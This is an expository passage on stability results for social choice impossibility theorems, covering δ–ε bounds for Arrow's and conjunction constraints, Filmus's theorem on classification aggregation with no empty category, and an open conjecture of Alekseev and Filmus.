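By contrast, Keller's δ for Arrow's constraint shrinks only as the cube of ε. Alekseev and Filmus conjecture that the best δ in their theorem is polynomial in ε, or even linear. This δ cannot be linear for every constraint, because Keller's example shows that a cubic δ is nearly the best possible for Arrow's. Filmus later described the dependence in Mossel's theorem as linear, which the same example rules out.

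A linear bound also fails for the conjunction rule. Suppose the court accepts the first premise only if seven particular judges all do, accepts the second only if seven other judges all do, and always rejects the conclusion. It accepts each premise with probability 1/128, so it breaks the constraint with probability 1/128², or about 0.006 per cent. The nearest rule that never breaks the constraint also always rejects one of the premises, and its distance from the court's rule is 1/128. With larger groups of judges, the same construction shows that δ cannot be larger than about ε².

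### Sorting objects with no category left empty

Some collective decisions involve questions with more than two possible answers. In *Classification aggregation* (May 2026), Filmus considers a group that must sort m objects into r categories, leaving none empty. For example, a department might assign its staff to committees that each need at least one member. Each voter proposes an assignment that meets this condition, and the group assigns each object using only the voters' proposals for that object.

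Filmus assumes that m ≥ r ≥ 2, apart from the case m = r = 2. Voters draw their proposals independently from a distribution that gives every acceptable assignment a positive probability and does not change when we relabel the categories. For every sufficiently small ε > 0, there is then a δ > 0, independent of the number of voters, with the following property:

> Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, society leaves no category empty, and that no object goes to any one category with probability 1 − ε or more. Then there are one voter and one rearrangement of the categories such that, for every object, applying the rearrangement to that voter's choice gives society's choice with probability at least 1 − ε.

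The case of two objects and two categories is different because each voter must put the objects in different categories. With an odd number of voters, majority voting on each object then also puts them in different categories, and no voter is a dictator.

The condition on nearly constant functions is necessary because society could always put at least one particular object in each category, whatever the votes. As with rankings, requiring unanimity does not exclude rules close to such rules. Filmus shows that the exact polymorphisms are the rules that fix an object in every category and the rules that copy one voter up to a rearrangement.

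When there are more objects than categories, the theorem follows from a version of Alekseev and Filmus's result for larger answer sets. That version requires every question to be flexible, which means that some allowed pattern stays allowed however we change the answer to that question. This holds here because the other objects can fill every category, so the remaining object can go anywhere. With equal numbers of objects and categories, moving any object leaves its category empty, so no question is flexible.

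Filmus handles this case with a Fourier argument similar to Kalai's. Society must almost never put two objects in the same category. Let pᵢ and pⱼ be the probabilities that two different objects go to a given category. Then, up to a small error,

> (r − 1)² pᵢpⱼ ≤ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ).

For each category, these probabilities add up to nearly 1 over all the objects, so either one object nearly always goes to the category, or every object goes there with probability close to 1/r. In the second case the inequality is nearly an equality, so almost all of the Fourier weight is on levels zero and one. We can then use a version of the Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem to find the single voter. This argument gives a δ of order ε⁴, instead of one of tower type.

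Filmus also proves a theorem for voters who divide objects into groups by saying, for each pair, whether the two belong together. If society's answers are nearly always consistent, and there is no pair that it nearly always separates, then its rule is close to an oligarchy, meaning a rule that puts two objects together only when every member of some fixed set of voters does.

Alekseev and Filmus conjecture that their theorem holds for every constraint on any finite set of answers, without the flexibility condition. The simplest case their method cannot handle has three questions, each answered 0, 1 or 2, where the sum of the answers must not be divisible by 3.
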